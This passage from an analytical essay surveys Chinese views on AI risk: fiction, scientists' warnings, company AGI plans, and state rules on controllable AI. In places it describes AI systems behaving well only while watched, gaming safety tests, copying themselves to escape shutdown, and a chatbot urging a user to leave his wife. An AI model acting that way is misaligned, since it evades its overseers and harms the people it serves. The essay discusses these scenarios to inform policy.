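That autumn he sounded much warmer about AI. He told the party newspaper People's Daily that evolution had prepared people for life on Earth, not for the universe. He said AI could carry civilisation further, and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful", as Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization* reports. In the Italian version of the interview, Chen Yuanyuan's *Intelligenza Artificiale ed esplorazione spaziale*, he says he is very fond of AI. He also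 now thinks people will probably merge with AI, since they can join it if they cannot beat it. This is hard to reconcile with the express train. Perhaps he thinks merging will work only if progress is slow, but he does not say so.

Liu's consolation depends on what a person values. If the main aim is for something from Earth to reach the stars, a machine will do as well as a crew, and Liu has long thought that a future without interstellar travel would be bleak. This offers little consolation to people who want to survive. Liu also does not say whether his machine heirs would feel anything, which Zhai and Peng would require before calling them descendants. He evidently still cares who makes the journey, since he says in the same interview that sending probes to other worlds is not enough because human arrival has a meaning of its own.

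Liu also compares AI to aliens, and says that if it crosses the singularity while people stay as they are, survival becomes the first question. In *The Dark Forest*, the second volume of his trilogy, civilisations cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly leap ahead, so it is safest to destroy any others they find. Applied to AI, this reasoning creates a temptation to strike first, which is also a problem for Wang and Ma's plan for a mixed society. However, the novel's logic relies on the distance between stars, which makes trust nearly impossible. People can question and test an AI system every day, though a clever one might learn to pass the tests.

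Liu would not take the comparison that far. He now says he invented the trilogy's darkest ideas to hold readers' attention. He would hesitate to include them again because so many people take them for real laws of the universe, and he feels he lit a fire he can no longer control.

### Chinese partners and Western rebels

Western fiction has many machine revolts, beginning with the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". But in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines quietly run the world economy for people's benefit, and in the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture books, vastly superior artificial minds look after humans, who live very pleasantly. The American writer Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people who spend years raising digital creatures and worry that others will exploit the creatures.

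In Chinese stories and films, MOSS plots against humanity and the digital republic rebels. *Artificial Gods*, an anthology by twelve Chinese writers, includes both "powerful destroyer" and "innocent creature" machines, according to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*.

Some works are hard to assign to either side. Ken Liu, an American novelist born in China, has translated both Liu Cixin and Laozi. In his thriller *All That We See or Seem* (2025), a hacker searches for an artist who uses AI to help large audiences dream together. In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, Ken Liu said the deeper danger of AI is systems that train people to behave like machines, which is almost exactly what the gardener feared.

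Chinese authors are often the most sceptical about the contrast between Chinese and Western stories. At the second workshop, the novelist Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness", and Chen Qiufan said that his whole generation had started by imitating Western writers. The critic Sanfeng traced much recent Chinese fiction about AI to the British television series *Black Mirror*. In *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事* (2026) ("How science fiction can tell China's story well"), Liu Cixin says that the genre's strength lies in what human cultures have in common, and Wang Jinkang broadly agrees. But Liu also told the Brazilian magazine Veja, in *Cixin Liu, o autor futurista chinês que conquistou Barack Obama*, that taking the whole planet along instead of escaping in ships reflects a Chinese attachment to home. So what characters try to save may well differ by country, even if writers in both places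 distrust the machines.

A few counterexamples cannot rule out a difference on average. To measure one, researchers would have to count how stories end in a fair sample from each side, and neither workshop report includes such a count. A sample of printed Chinese books would also miss some of the evidence, including the uprising in *China 2185*.

Writers may also make the contrast truer over time. In 2020 Chen dismissed decorating stories with Chinese symbols as laboured, though he hoped for a future built on a truly Chinese order of science and technology. In *人工智能时代的科幻创作* ("Science fiction in the age of AI", 2025), which opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping, he calls for "narrative sovereignty" and for stories about technology that express Eastern wisdom. If publishers and officials reward such stories, Chinese fiction may portray machines as more harmonious, whatever writers privately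 expect of real ones.

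## What scientists and company founders say

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long post on superintelligence that ended by asking whether a superintelligent machine would be a kindly god. A Chinese translation spread on WeChat the next month. William Wang (王威廉), then an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in June with a column titled "Singularity theory: a scientific theory of AI, or junk science?" He complained that the post's hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data, and asked what Kurzweil's purpose was in promoting the idea of the singularity.

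Many Chinese engineers would still agree with him. But some of the country's most senior computer scientists now warn publicly about losing control of AI, while the heads of several companies say they are building AGI. The scientists talk about the danger far more than the founders do.

### Whether to try

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University who wrote a standard Chinese textbook on the subject, published an essay on strong AI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. He used the term for a machine with its own mind and consciousness that is at least as capable as a person. He wrote that mainstream researchers had never tried to build one, only tools that did particular tasks intelligently, and that improving those tools would not produce a mind. He also argued that serious researchers should leave strong AI alone even if it was possible,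 because a machine with its own will and superior abilities would have no reason to go on serving people and might threaten humanity's survival.

Researchers could easily accept Zhou's rule against building a conscious machine in 2018, because few of them were working on one. It would be much harder for a company to accept once it had told investors that AGI was its goal. The rule would also allow an unconscious system that could outwit people.

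Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied soon afterwards that engineers might reach strong AI by copying the brain's structure in fine detail, before anyone understood how the brain thinks. If he is right, people cannot assume they are safe from strong AI just because they don't yet understand thinking.

Huang later worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Their team's paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), attributes these dangers to opaque models, unreliable technology and uncontrollable machine consciousness. It proposes assessing a system's ability, motives and behaviour. Motives are the hardest to assess, because a capable system with bad motives might behave well while people are watching it.

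For the research stage, Liu and colleagues recommended sounder theory, interpretable models, strict limits on an AGI's basic values and common technical standards. They said that once a system was in use, developers should guard against dangers that people cause, select the system's motives and give it human values. "Motivation selection" is Bostrom's term for shaping a machine's goals rather than limiting its abilities, so leading Chinese computer scientists were using his vocabulary by then. Zhao Tingyang, by contrast, thinks nobody should teach machines human values. In either case, nobody could check which values a machine had acquired without interpretable models.

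### The dialogues and the call for a ban

Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023 to agree on joint statements. The main signatories, according to Wasil and Durgin, include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is also at Tsinghua. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed with them. Xue Lan, who studies public policy at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also taken part.

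In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked developers to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross agreed red lines. They wanted operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. The following year the participants wrote that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes".

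The demand about copies is particularly hard for Chinese companies to meet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download. A company can withdraw its own service in minutes, but it cannot recall files from other people's computers. Regulators would therefore have to find the problem before release, and the scientists did ask for checks at that stage.

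In 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and said that if humankind had a choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote, in a paper that Wasil and Durgin also quote, that if AI ever set off an intelligence explosion, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a much stronger statement. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed it, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi apparently did too. A prohibition puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas the earlier call for red lines left them free to continue until someone detected a danger.

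The statement does not cover human-level AGI, so a scientist can sign it and go on working towards AGI. Zhang and Yao both expect machines to keep advancing and have described the stages. Supporting the ban while working towards AGI is consistent only if people can stop between AGI and superintelligence. If an AGI could do AI research as well as its makers, the gap might be short, so governments would need the ban in force before the first AGI appeared.

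Scientists who sign such statements accept their wording, but their signatures do not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies, as a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy advocates who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang Tiejun, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen and Tsinghua's Zhang Bo among the scientists most vocal on safety.

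### Zeng Yi on living with superior machines

Zeng has warned about extinction more often than anyone else in this group. He told the UN Security Council that the risk exists in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". MIRI, an American institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, includes these remarks in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023, Zeng signed both the letter asking for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Most participants in a Chinese survey by Zeng and Sun also saw strong AI as an existential risk (*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, 2023).

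His long-term answer is symbiosis, a society that natural life shares with what he calls living AI. In slides for a talk, Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, argues as follows:

1. Aligning AI with human values is already very challenging.
2. Aligning humans with the future is harder still, because AI that can evolve by itself adapts easily, while human minds evolve slowly.
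3. Human values must therefore be able to change, and a shared society needs "beneficial" humans as well as beneficial AI.

This explains why he keeps returning to how people treat animals. He has said that humans, not AI, are the biggest bottleneck to coexistence. But a machine could understand a good example and still have no motive to follow it, which is also a problem for Bing Song's hope that people can be role models for AI.

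The third step also carries a risk, because people and machines could come to agree through people giving up values they were right to hold. Zeng could fairly reply that human values have improved before, as when people came to reject slavery, and that he wants another change of that sort. But the abolitionists were arguing with other people, and a superintelligence arguing for a change in human values might be much more persuasive than the quality of its arguments warranted.

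Zeng sees safety work as necessary alongside symbiosis. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes how his Beijing institute uses a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench to study catastrophic and existential risks.

### Jack Ma and Elon Musk in Shanghai

Jack Ma, who was about to retire as chairman of Alibaba, made the best-known statement of Chinese business optimism at the same conference on 29 August 2019. He shared the stage with Elon Musk for about 45 minutes and said that to him AI stood for "Alibaba Intelligence".

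Ma argued that computers could not surpass people because people had invented computers, and he had never seen a computer invent a person. Musk thought clever people's biggest mistake was to believe they were clever, and compared humans facing advanced AI to chimpanzees trying to understand humans. Musk had the stronger argument, because people can make things that surpass them. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, could not have beaten it at Go.

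Ma then argued that a computer has a chip while a person has a heart, where wisdom comes from. Musk answered that computers would think so fast that human speech would sound to them like slow whale song. Ma may be right that wisdom needs experience and feeling, but Musk was talking about speed, and his point would stand even if no machine ever became wise.

Ma also thought competing with computers at Go was as foolish as racing a car on foot. People still enjoy running, and Go players did learn to enjoy the game again. But cars do not compete with runners, and people could not ignore a machine that competed with them for electricity or political influence.

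Ma predicted that AI would let people work three days a week, four hours a day. Musk expected it to make jobs rather pointless. He said writing AI would be the last job, until AI wrote its own software. Ma, who said he was not a technologist, did not address this idea, known as recursive self-improvement.

Ma also said that nearly all of humanity's predictions about the future had been wrong, and that the few correct ones were accidents. This is a reasonable warning about Musk's forecasts, but it applies equally to Ma's own prediction of a twelve-hour working week. If nobody can predict what AI will do, people have less reason to be calm. Musk replied "famous last words" when Ma said he did not see AI as a threat because people were intelligent enough to learn.

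### The companies' plans

Six years later, Alibaba's leadership had adopted Musk's view of what machines could do. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was a certainty but only the starting point, and that the goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them by using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (over 50 billion dollars) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add more.

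*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay by Qian for ChinaTalk, describes Wu's reasoning about the third stage. Wu argues that existing data, however much there is, contains only what people have already expressed. An AI system connected to the physical world would gain new experience with every action. It could then improve its own training infrastructure and data, and eventually redesign its own model. The conference took place four weeks before the call for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba's third stage is what the signatories want to prohibit until scientists agree that it is safe.

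Other founders aim at AGI but mention superintelligence less readily. Afra Wang notes in *Mandate of AI*, a 2026 essay on her visits to Chinese laboratories, that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, a rival, works on speech and video as well as text.

It is hard to tell how deeply they mean it. "H", an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, told Afra Wang in 2025 that he could identify perhaps only Liang as genuinely committed to AGI. In Wang's *Topology of "China AI"*, he blames a philosophical climate that does not encourage faith in technology. This is one man's impression, but he cites the consistency of Liang's engineering to support it. Liang is convinced that AGI must be sparse, like the brain, using only a small part of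 itself at any moment. DeepSeek therefore builds "mixture of experts" models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion, or 5.5 per cent, to process each piece.

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define AGI as a system smart enough to do human work. The laboratories see it as one long-term goal among several and do not think of it as conscious or godlike. But AI research is human work too, so a system that fully met the definition could do the research that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

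Other prominent people think pursuing AGI is a distraction. Qian reports that Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, says bringing practical AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI, and that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants AGI but objects to the American way of pursuing it. In an interview summarised by Yuan (2025) in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he says China should explore several routes, including modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. Zhu calls the competition a struggle to control the narrative as well as the technology.

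### Bodies or code

Qian argues that Chinese and American builders expect AGI to arrive by different routes. The main theory at the leading American laboratories is that it will come through recursive self-improvement in software, starting with the automation of coding. Sam Altman hopes this process will be fully automated in 2028. Embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, has a larger role in the Chinese theory.

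Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes the process as a closed loop. Engineers first build a brain that handles language and images. The brain needs a world model to predict the results of its actions, as a person predicts that a pushed glass will fall. Engineers then give it hands and feet. The robot acts, compares the result with its prediction, and learns from the difference. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical one. Zhou Bowen also puts embodiment last.

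The choice of route affects how much warning people might get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each turn of the loop makes a system 10 per cent better, so its ability doubles in a little over seven turns. Doubling would take under two months if each turn needs a week of computing, but more than three and a half years if each needs six months of robot trials. More robots could gather data faster, but they could not shorten an experiment whose result takes a month to appear.

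The embodied route is attractive to China because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, while its factories can build robots cheaply. Qian suspects that these constraints, the government's emphasis on practical uses and sincere belief have developed together. She says the same about Americans, who have plenty of chips but less manufacturing, and favour a theory that makes chips an advantage.

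The companies' own statements only partly fit her contrast. By Qian's own account, DeepSeek works on models that combine text with images but shows no clear interest in robots. Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and ByteDance and Tencent have put more into world models. Andrew Yao thinks embodied AI is crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. American groups, including Google DeepMind, are building world models too.

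The word "embodied" is also broader in Chinese usage than an English reader might expect. *China's Embodied AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, quotes Chinese scientists who call embodied AI a paradigm for achieving AGI, but notes that "embodiment" in China covers virtual settings as well as physical ones. By that usage, a software agent that acts in a simulated world may count as embodied AI, and so would much American work on agents.

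The laboratories' work weakens the contrast further. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" that fed records of agents using tools back into training, and said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. These are the developers' own claims, and an AI system that writes most of a company's code does not necessarily decide what to build or recognise bad ideas. But both claims concern software work that does not require robots. Afra Wang likewise found that almost every laboratory she visited treated coding ability as a top priority. The headline of the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy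 grail* (June 2026) described the holy grail as self-improving technology.

Robots may not free China from its shortage of chips either. Graylin and colleagues judge that China does lead in robot hardware, but that the bottleneck is the software robots use to learn to handle objects, which is the part most exposed to chip restrictions. Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker, built only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still does about 80 per cent of its assembly by hand.

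The difference between China and the United States is mainly one of theory. Chinese scientists talk more about giving AI a body than American scientists do, and local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. But Chinese language-model companies are automating their own programming much as American companies are, even if they use different terms for it.

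Afra Wang also concludes from the embodied theory that an embodied AI remains an instrument that people deploy in factories and hospitals, whereas recursive self-improvement makes AI the agent of its own future. Her description fits a robot that packs boxes. It hardly fits the "self-evolving embodied AI" that researchers at Tsinghua have proposed, because that system would revise its own goals from experience, as well as continuously updating its memory and model.

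Capable robots would also let a superintelligence run its power stations and chip factories without people, although the embodied route may be slower.

### Why founders seldom speak of humanity's fate

Chinese founders and their staff rarely discuss whether their products will save or ruin humanity, as American founders often do. Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models, visited many of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that far fewer researchers there had sophisticated opinions about long-term social risks or a drive to influence them. They saw their role as building the best model and were simply confused by questions about how models ought to behave. Many of the main contributors were still students.

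Lambert first attributed this to extreme humility, saying that researchers did not want to comment on matters they were not informed about. On 7 May he corrected the passage, writing that humility might play a part but that the researchers had also grown up in a system that does not encourage opinions about how society should change.

Afra Wang, who was on the same trip and the only one in the group who grew up in China, thinks temperament has little to do with it. She describes an unwritten social contract under which the state defines the future and the companies build it. In her account, questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds. When the visitors asked researchers about AGI, the researchers kept giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. Robot makers said they hoped to relieve the labour shortage.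 She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say", since the listeners were Westerners who might write down anything.

If modesty were the main reason founders are quiet, professors should be at least as quiet. Under Wang's rule, professors at state institutions may speak while companies hold back, which is close to what happens. Yao, Xue and Zeng all work at state institutions, and Zhang Ya-Qin made his remark about uranium while at Tsinghua, after leaving Baidu. The subject itself is not forbidden. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published an article warning that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

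Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, also seems to adjust what he says to his audience. Afra Wang remembered him talking with intense idealism about terraforming the Earth with robots. Yet when interviewers ask why he builds humanoids, he says it makes money. Unitree was preparing to list on the stock market in Shanghai when she wrote this, which would give a founder reason to be careful.

Two exceptions are Zhou Hongyi, who speculated about conscious machines on Weibo, and Wu Yongming, who announced a plan for superintelligence on stage. But Wu presented superintelligence as a source of progress and growth, which fits the state's account of the future. Founders also remember what happened to Jack Ma. In October 2020 he publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and less than two weeks later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group. He then almost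 disappeared from public life. The quarrel was about finance, but founders learned from it that public criticism could do serious harm to them and their companies. DeepSeek has another reason to be discreet, because it is now partly state-owned.

In July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found little sign that the companies were working hard on the danger in private, which makes their public silence matter more. Chinese developers mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people told them that American chip restrictions made things worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. That is plausible, but the argument also suits people who want more chips, and a laboratory that got them might use them to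 train a bigger model rather than on more testing.

A commenter on Lambert's essay, who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he had named, doubted that engineering skill alone would be enough to build a superintelligence. The commenter wrote that it also takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and a grasp of politics and morality, but that in practice power and a pure engineering mindset often overwhelm these broader views.

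## The state's demand that AI stay controllable

Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, so their safety work depends largely on what the government wants them to control. Since 2017, officials have wanted China to develop and use AI as fast as it can, and they have wanted the technology to be 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". The wording has barely changed, but officials have applied it to an industry, a supply chain and the machines themselves. They also want to control the content people get from the machines.

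### One phrase in several documents

In its AI development plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, asked officials to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). On this wording, the government would be steering the progress of an industry. Just before this passage, the plan lists the dangers, mainly disruption to jobs, law, privacy and international relations. It also mentions "robot alienation", the closest it comes to science fiction, but does not explain the term.

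The same plan gives AI a part in controlling people. The State Council expected AI to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable by detecting changes in how groups think and feel. It also told officials to spread news of AI's achievements until everyone supported its development, and to carry out "timely public opinion guidance".

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, says that developers must make AI easier to explain and predict, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is close to what Western researchers mean by control, and it makes developers responsible for maintaining it.

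Under neighbouring clauses in the initiative, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere with another country's "social systems and social order", or use a technological monopoly to disrupt the supply chain. A Chinese diplomat could therefore cite the initiative against an AI agent that escapes human control, but also against a foreign chatbot that criticises the Party or an American export rule.

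In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping used "controllable" in two senses. He called for chips and software that are 自主可控, free of foreign control. He also demanded systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state news agency's summary.

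Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* translates 自主可控 as "self-controlled". An English reader could easily think this means AI that controls itself, which is nearly the opposite of what Xi wants. The Chinese term is similarly ambiguous, because engineers also use 自主 ("autonomous") for robots that act on their own.

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into every part of the economy. It lists opaque models, hallucination and discrimination as risks, and calls for compliant, transparent and trustworthy applications. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" appears in the part on international cooperation, as something countries should ensure together.

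In October 2025 the Party published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In them it told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and to strengthen governance through better laws, policies and ethical guidelines. Both documents are about regulators controlling how people use AI, and neither covers how to control a system smarter than its operators.

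Xi's statements in 2026 came closer to addressing that problem. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Donald Trump resisted curbs. When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He was repeating the 2023 clause about developers, but now made governments responsible.

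### Loss of control in the 2025 framework

The fullest official discussion of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. It was written by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and the national centre for network emergencies. In the first edition, a year earlier, they warned that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second edition adds "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle and calls for more agreement on tackling the risk together.

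The committee sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it, and those to society. Besides loss of control, they include the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the misuse of open-source models. The committee proposes grading each risk by where people use the system, on what scale, and how intelligent it is. Including intelligence is sensible, because grading by use alone would give a weak office assistant the same grade as a highly intelligent one, though only the latter might find a way round its restrictions.

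Officials plan to handle such risks much as they handle disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's emergency law:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
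3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

This is good evidence that officials take the danger seriously. But an earthquake or a failing dam does not react to the people dealing with it, whereas an AI system that had escaped control might take away their means of response and recovery. Safety therefore depends mostly on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues would agree, since they compare what they want to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

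They propose that regulators require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A company might promise, for example, to stop training a model if it could copy itself to another server without help, and to resume only after outsiders had checked the safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary version in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release.

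The main instruments differ a good deal in legal force:

| Instrument | Force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Registration and assessment of models offered to the public |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Binding | Monitoring of AI risks and security oversight |
| Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended standard | 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unreliable service |
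| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Loss of control, weapons, misuse and harm to society |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Incidents at generative AI services |
| Companies' AI Safety Commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Voluntary | Testing before and after release |

Calling the standard "recommended" is a little misleading, because it spells out how to meet the goals of the binding measures, and a company that wants approval has every reason to follow it. The framework is not tied in this way to a compulsory test for loss of control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. DeepSeek, one of the seventeen companies that signed the original commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication, but it has not published the results, so outsiders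 cannot tell how close any model came to replicating itself.

### Obedient to whom

The binding measures apply to models that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before releasing such a model, the provider must register it and pass a security assessment. One approval covers both political and technical requirements: the provider has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

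A model can be controllable without being politically compliant, and the reverse. A chatbot that writes a satire of a Party leader at its user's request, and stops as soon as the user tells it to, is fully under the user's control but not the Party's. An agent that avoids every forbidden subject but copies itself to a rented server to escape a shutdown would pass a test of its political content, even though no one controls it.

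The two kinds of control also need different tests. Under the standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. An occasional lapse may be tolerable in a chatbot, since officials can delete a post. But an agent with the same success rate would break its limits in about five of every hundred runs, and one escape might be enough for people to lose control of it.

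In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain how content control came to dominate the rules. Around 2020 the economy was strong and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, so the leadership felt able to discipline the technology industry. Regulators halted Ant Group's listing and fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars, and state bodies took seats on some company boards. Officials also worried that personalized news feeds were displacing the stories they wanted everyone to see. In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", a rule too vague to enforce.

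In a sense, the Party feared losing control to a machine, though the machine was only doing what its owners built it to do.

After ChatGPT showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, the leadership relaxed its control of AI. In April 2023 the regulator drafted rules that would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public and Baidu lobbied in private, and the final measures, issued that July, were milder. Singer and Sheehan see a recurring pattern in which the leadership uses technology for growth when it feels vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong.

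That pattern would be dangerous if it extended to control of machines, because the state would be most lenient when China was behind and its companies were racing hardest and most tempted to skip tests. It may not extend that far, because TC260 released the framework's first edition in September 2024 and a draft of the emergency guidelines that December, while Chinese companies were still trying to catch up. Singer and Sheehan add that the economy was still weak when DeepSeek's success restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025. Confidence and growth were moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made policy harder to predict.

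Content control has at least given the state a regulatory system it can build on. Regulators already know who the developers are, receive their models for registration, and can block a release. They could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new agency, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The biggest gap is that the 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public. A company could train a powerful model and use it internally for AI research, so an accident could happen before the assessment was due.

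### Sun Xiaoxia on fitting the law to the machine

China's leadership has promised to move ahead with drafting AI legislation, and lawyers disagree about where to start. In June 2026 the Zhejiang University law professor Sun Xiaoxia published *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China") in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. He argues that "risk anxiety" should not guide the law and that the law should not be based on a long list of dangers.

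Sun bases his alternative on the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, which joins 智 (judgement) to 能 (capability). Capability is what a system can do and how fast, while judgement includes understanding, explaining and correcting itself. Sun thinks today's systems are dangerous because they have plenty of capability and little judgement, not because they are too clever. He adds a third factor, 事 (the task). An opaque, highly autonomous model may do little harm in a video game and a great deal in a hospital, whereas a limited system that can explain itself may be acceptable even in a hospital. In his view, the law should assess systems by whether their capability, judgement and task fit together.

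Sun would therefore regulate by field. In courts and schools, judgement should come before capability and people should lead. In medicine, driving and military use, systems should have to meet strict standards for both capability and judgement. Finance and public administration should put fairness and proper procedure ahead of efficiency. Media and industry could put efficiency first, provided they respected copyright, truthfulness and workers' rights. He would also adjust the rules as AI passed through four stages, from one in which capability and judgement are both weak to one in which they merge. Since nobody can observe judgement directly, regulators would have to infer it from what they can test, such as whether a system can explain its answers or apply what it has learned in a new field.

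He says worried people commit something like the conjunction fallacy, because they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together. He is right that all four together are less likely than any one alone. If four independent risks each had a 20 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all four would be only 0.16 per cent. But legislators have to prepare for the chance that at least one comes true, which would be 59 per cent.

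Sun's scheme suits hospitals and courts well. It is less suited to loss of control, because the Western argument is about systems with strong capability and judgement but the wrong goals. Sun does say regulators should demand value alignment and human oversight. But an agent can change its task while it works. A company might approve one to fix software, then find it sending emails and renting computers.

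He complains that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by use, which may over-regulate immature technology and under-regulate highly autonomous systems whose risks cross from one field to another. The people he calls anxious share his worry about under-regulation.

### Opposite views in China Daily

China Daily published two articles with opposing views on superintelligence in early 2026. Neither was an editorial, and the paper noted on each that the views were not necessarily its own.

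*Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (Edesess, 5 January 2026) argues that people who expect AI to destroy humanity do not understand how language models work. Michael Edesess is a mathematician and economist who teaches part-time at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. His main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Edesess says the chatbot did "precisely what it was designed to do", because it had learned which words tend to follow which, the internet is full of romantic fiction, and Roose had asked about dark desires.

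This plausibly explains where the words came from without supposing that the chatbot was in love. It does not show that the chatbot was aligned. Microsoft wanted a search assistant, but the chatbot tried to break up a user's marriage. Alignment researchers study this difference between what developers want and what they train. Edesess also says such answers are predictable, although he reports that Microsoft could not explain this one when Roose called. His argument is even weaker when applied to newer systems, because developers now train many models to complete tasks as well as to continue text.

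On 12 February, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi by Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily. Zeng warned about small differences in goals and said it was better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. Zeng also said the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development.

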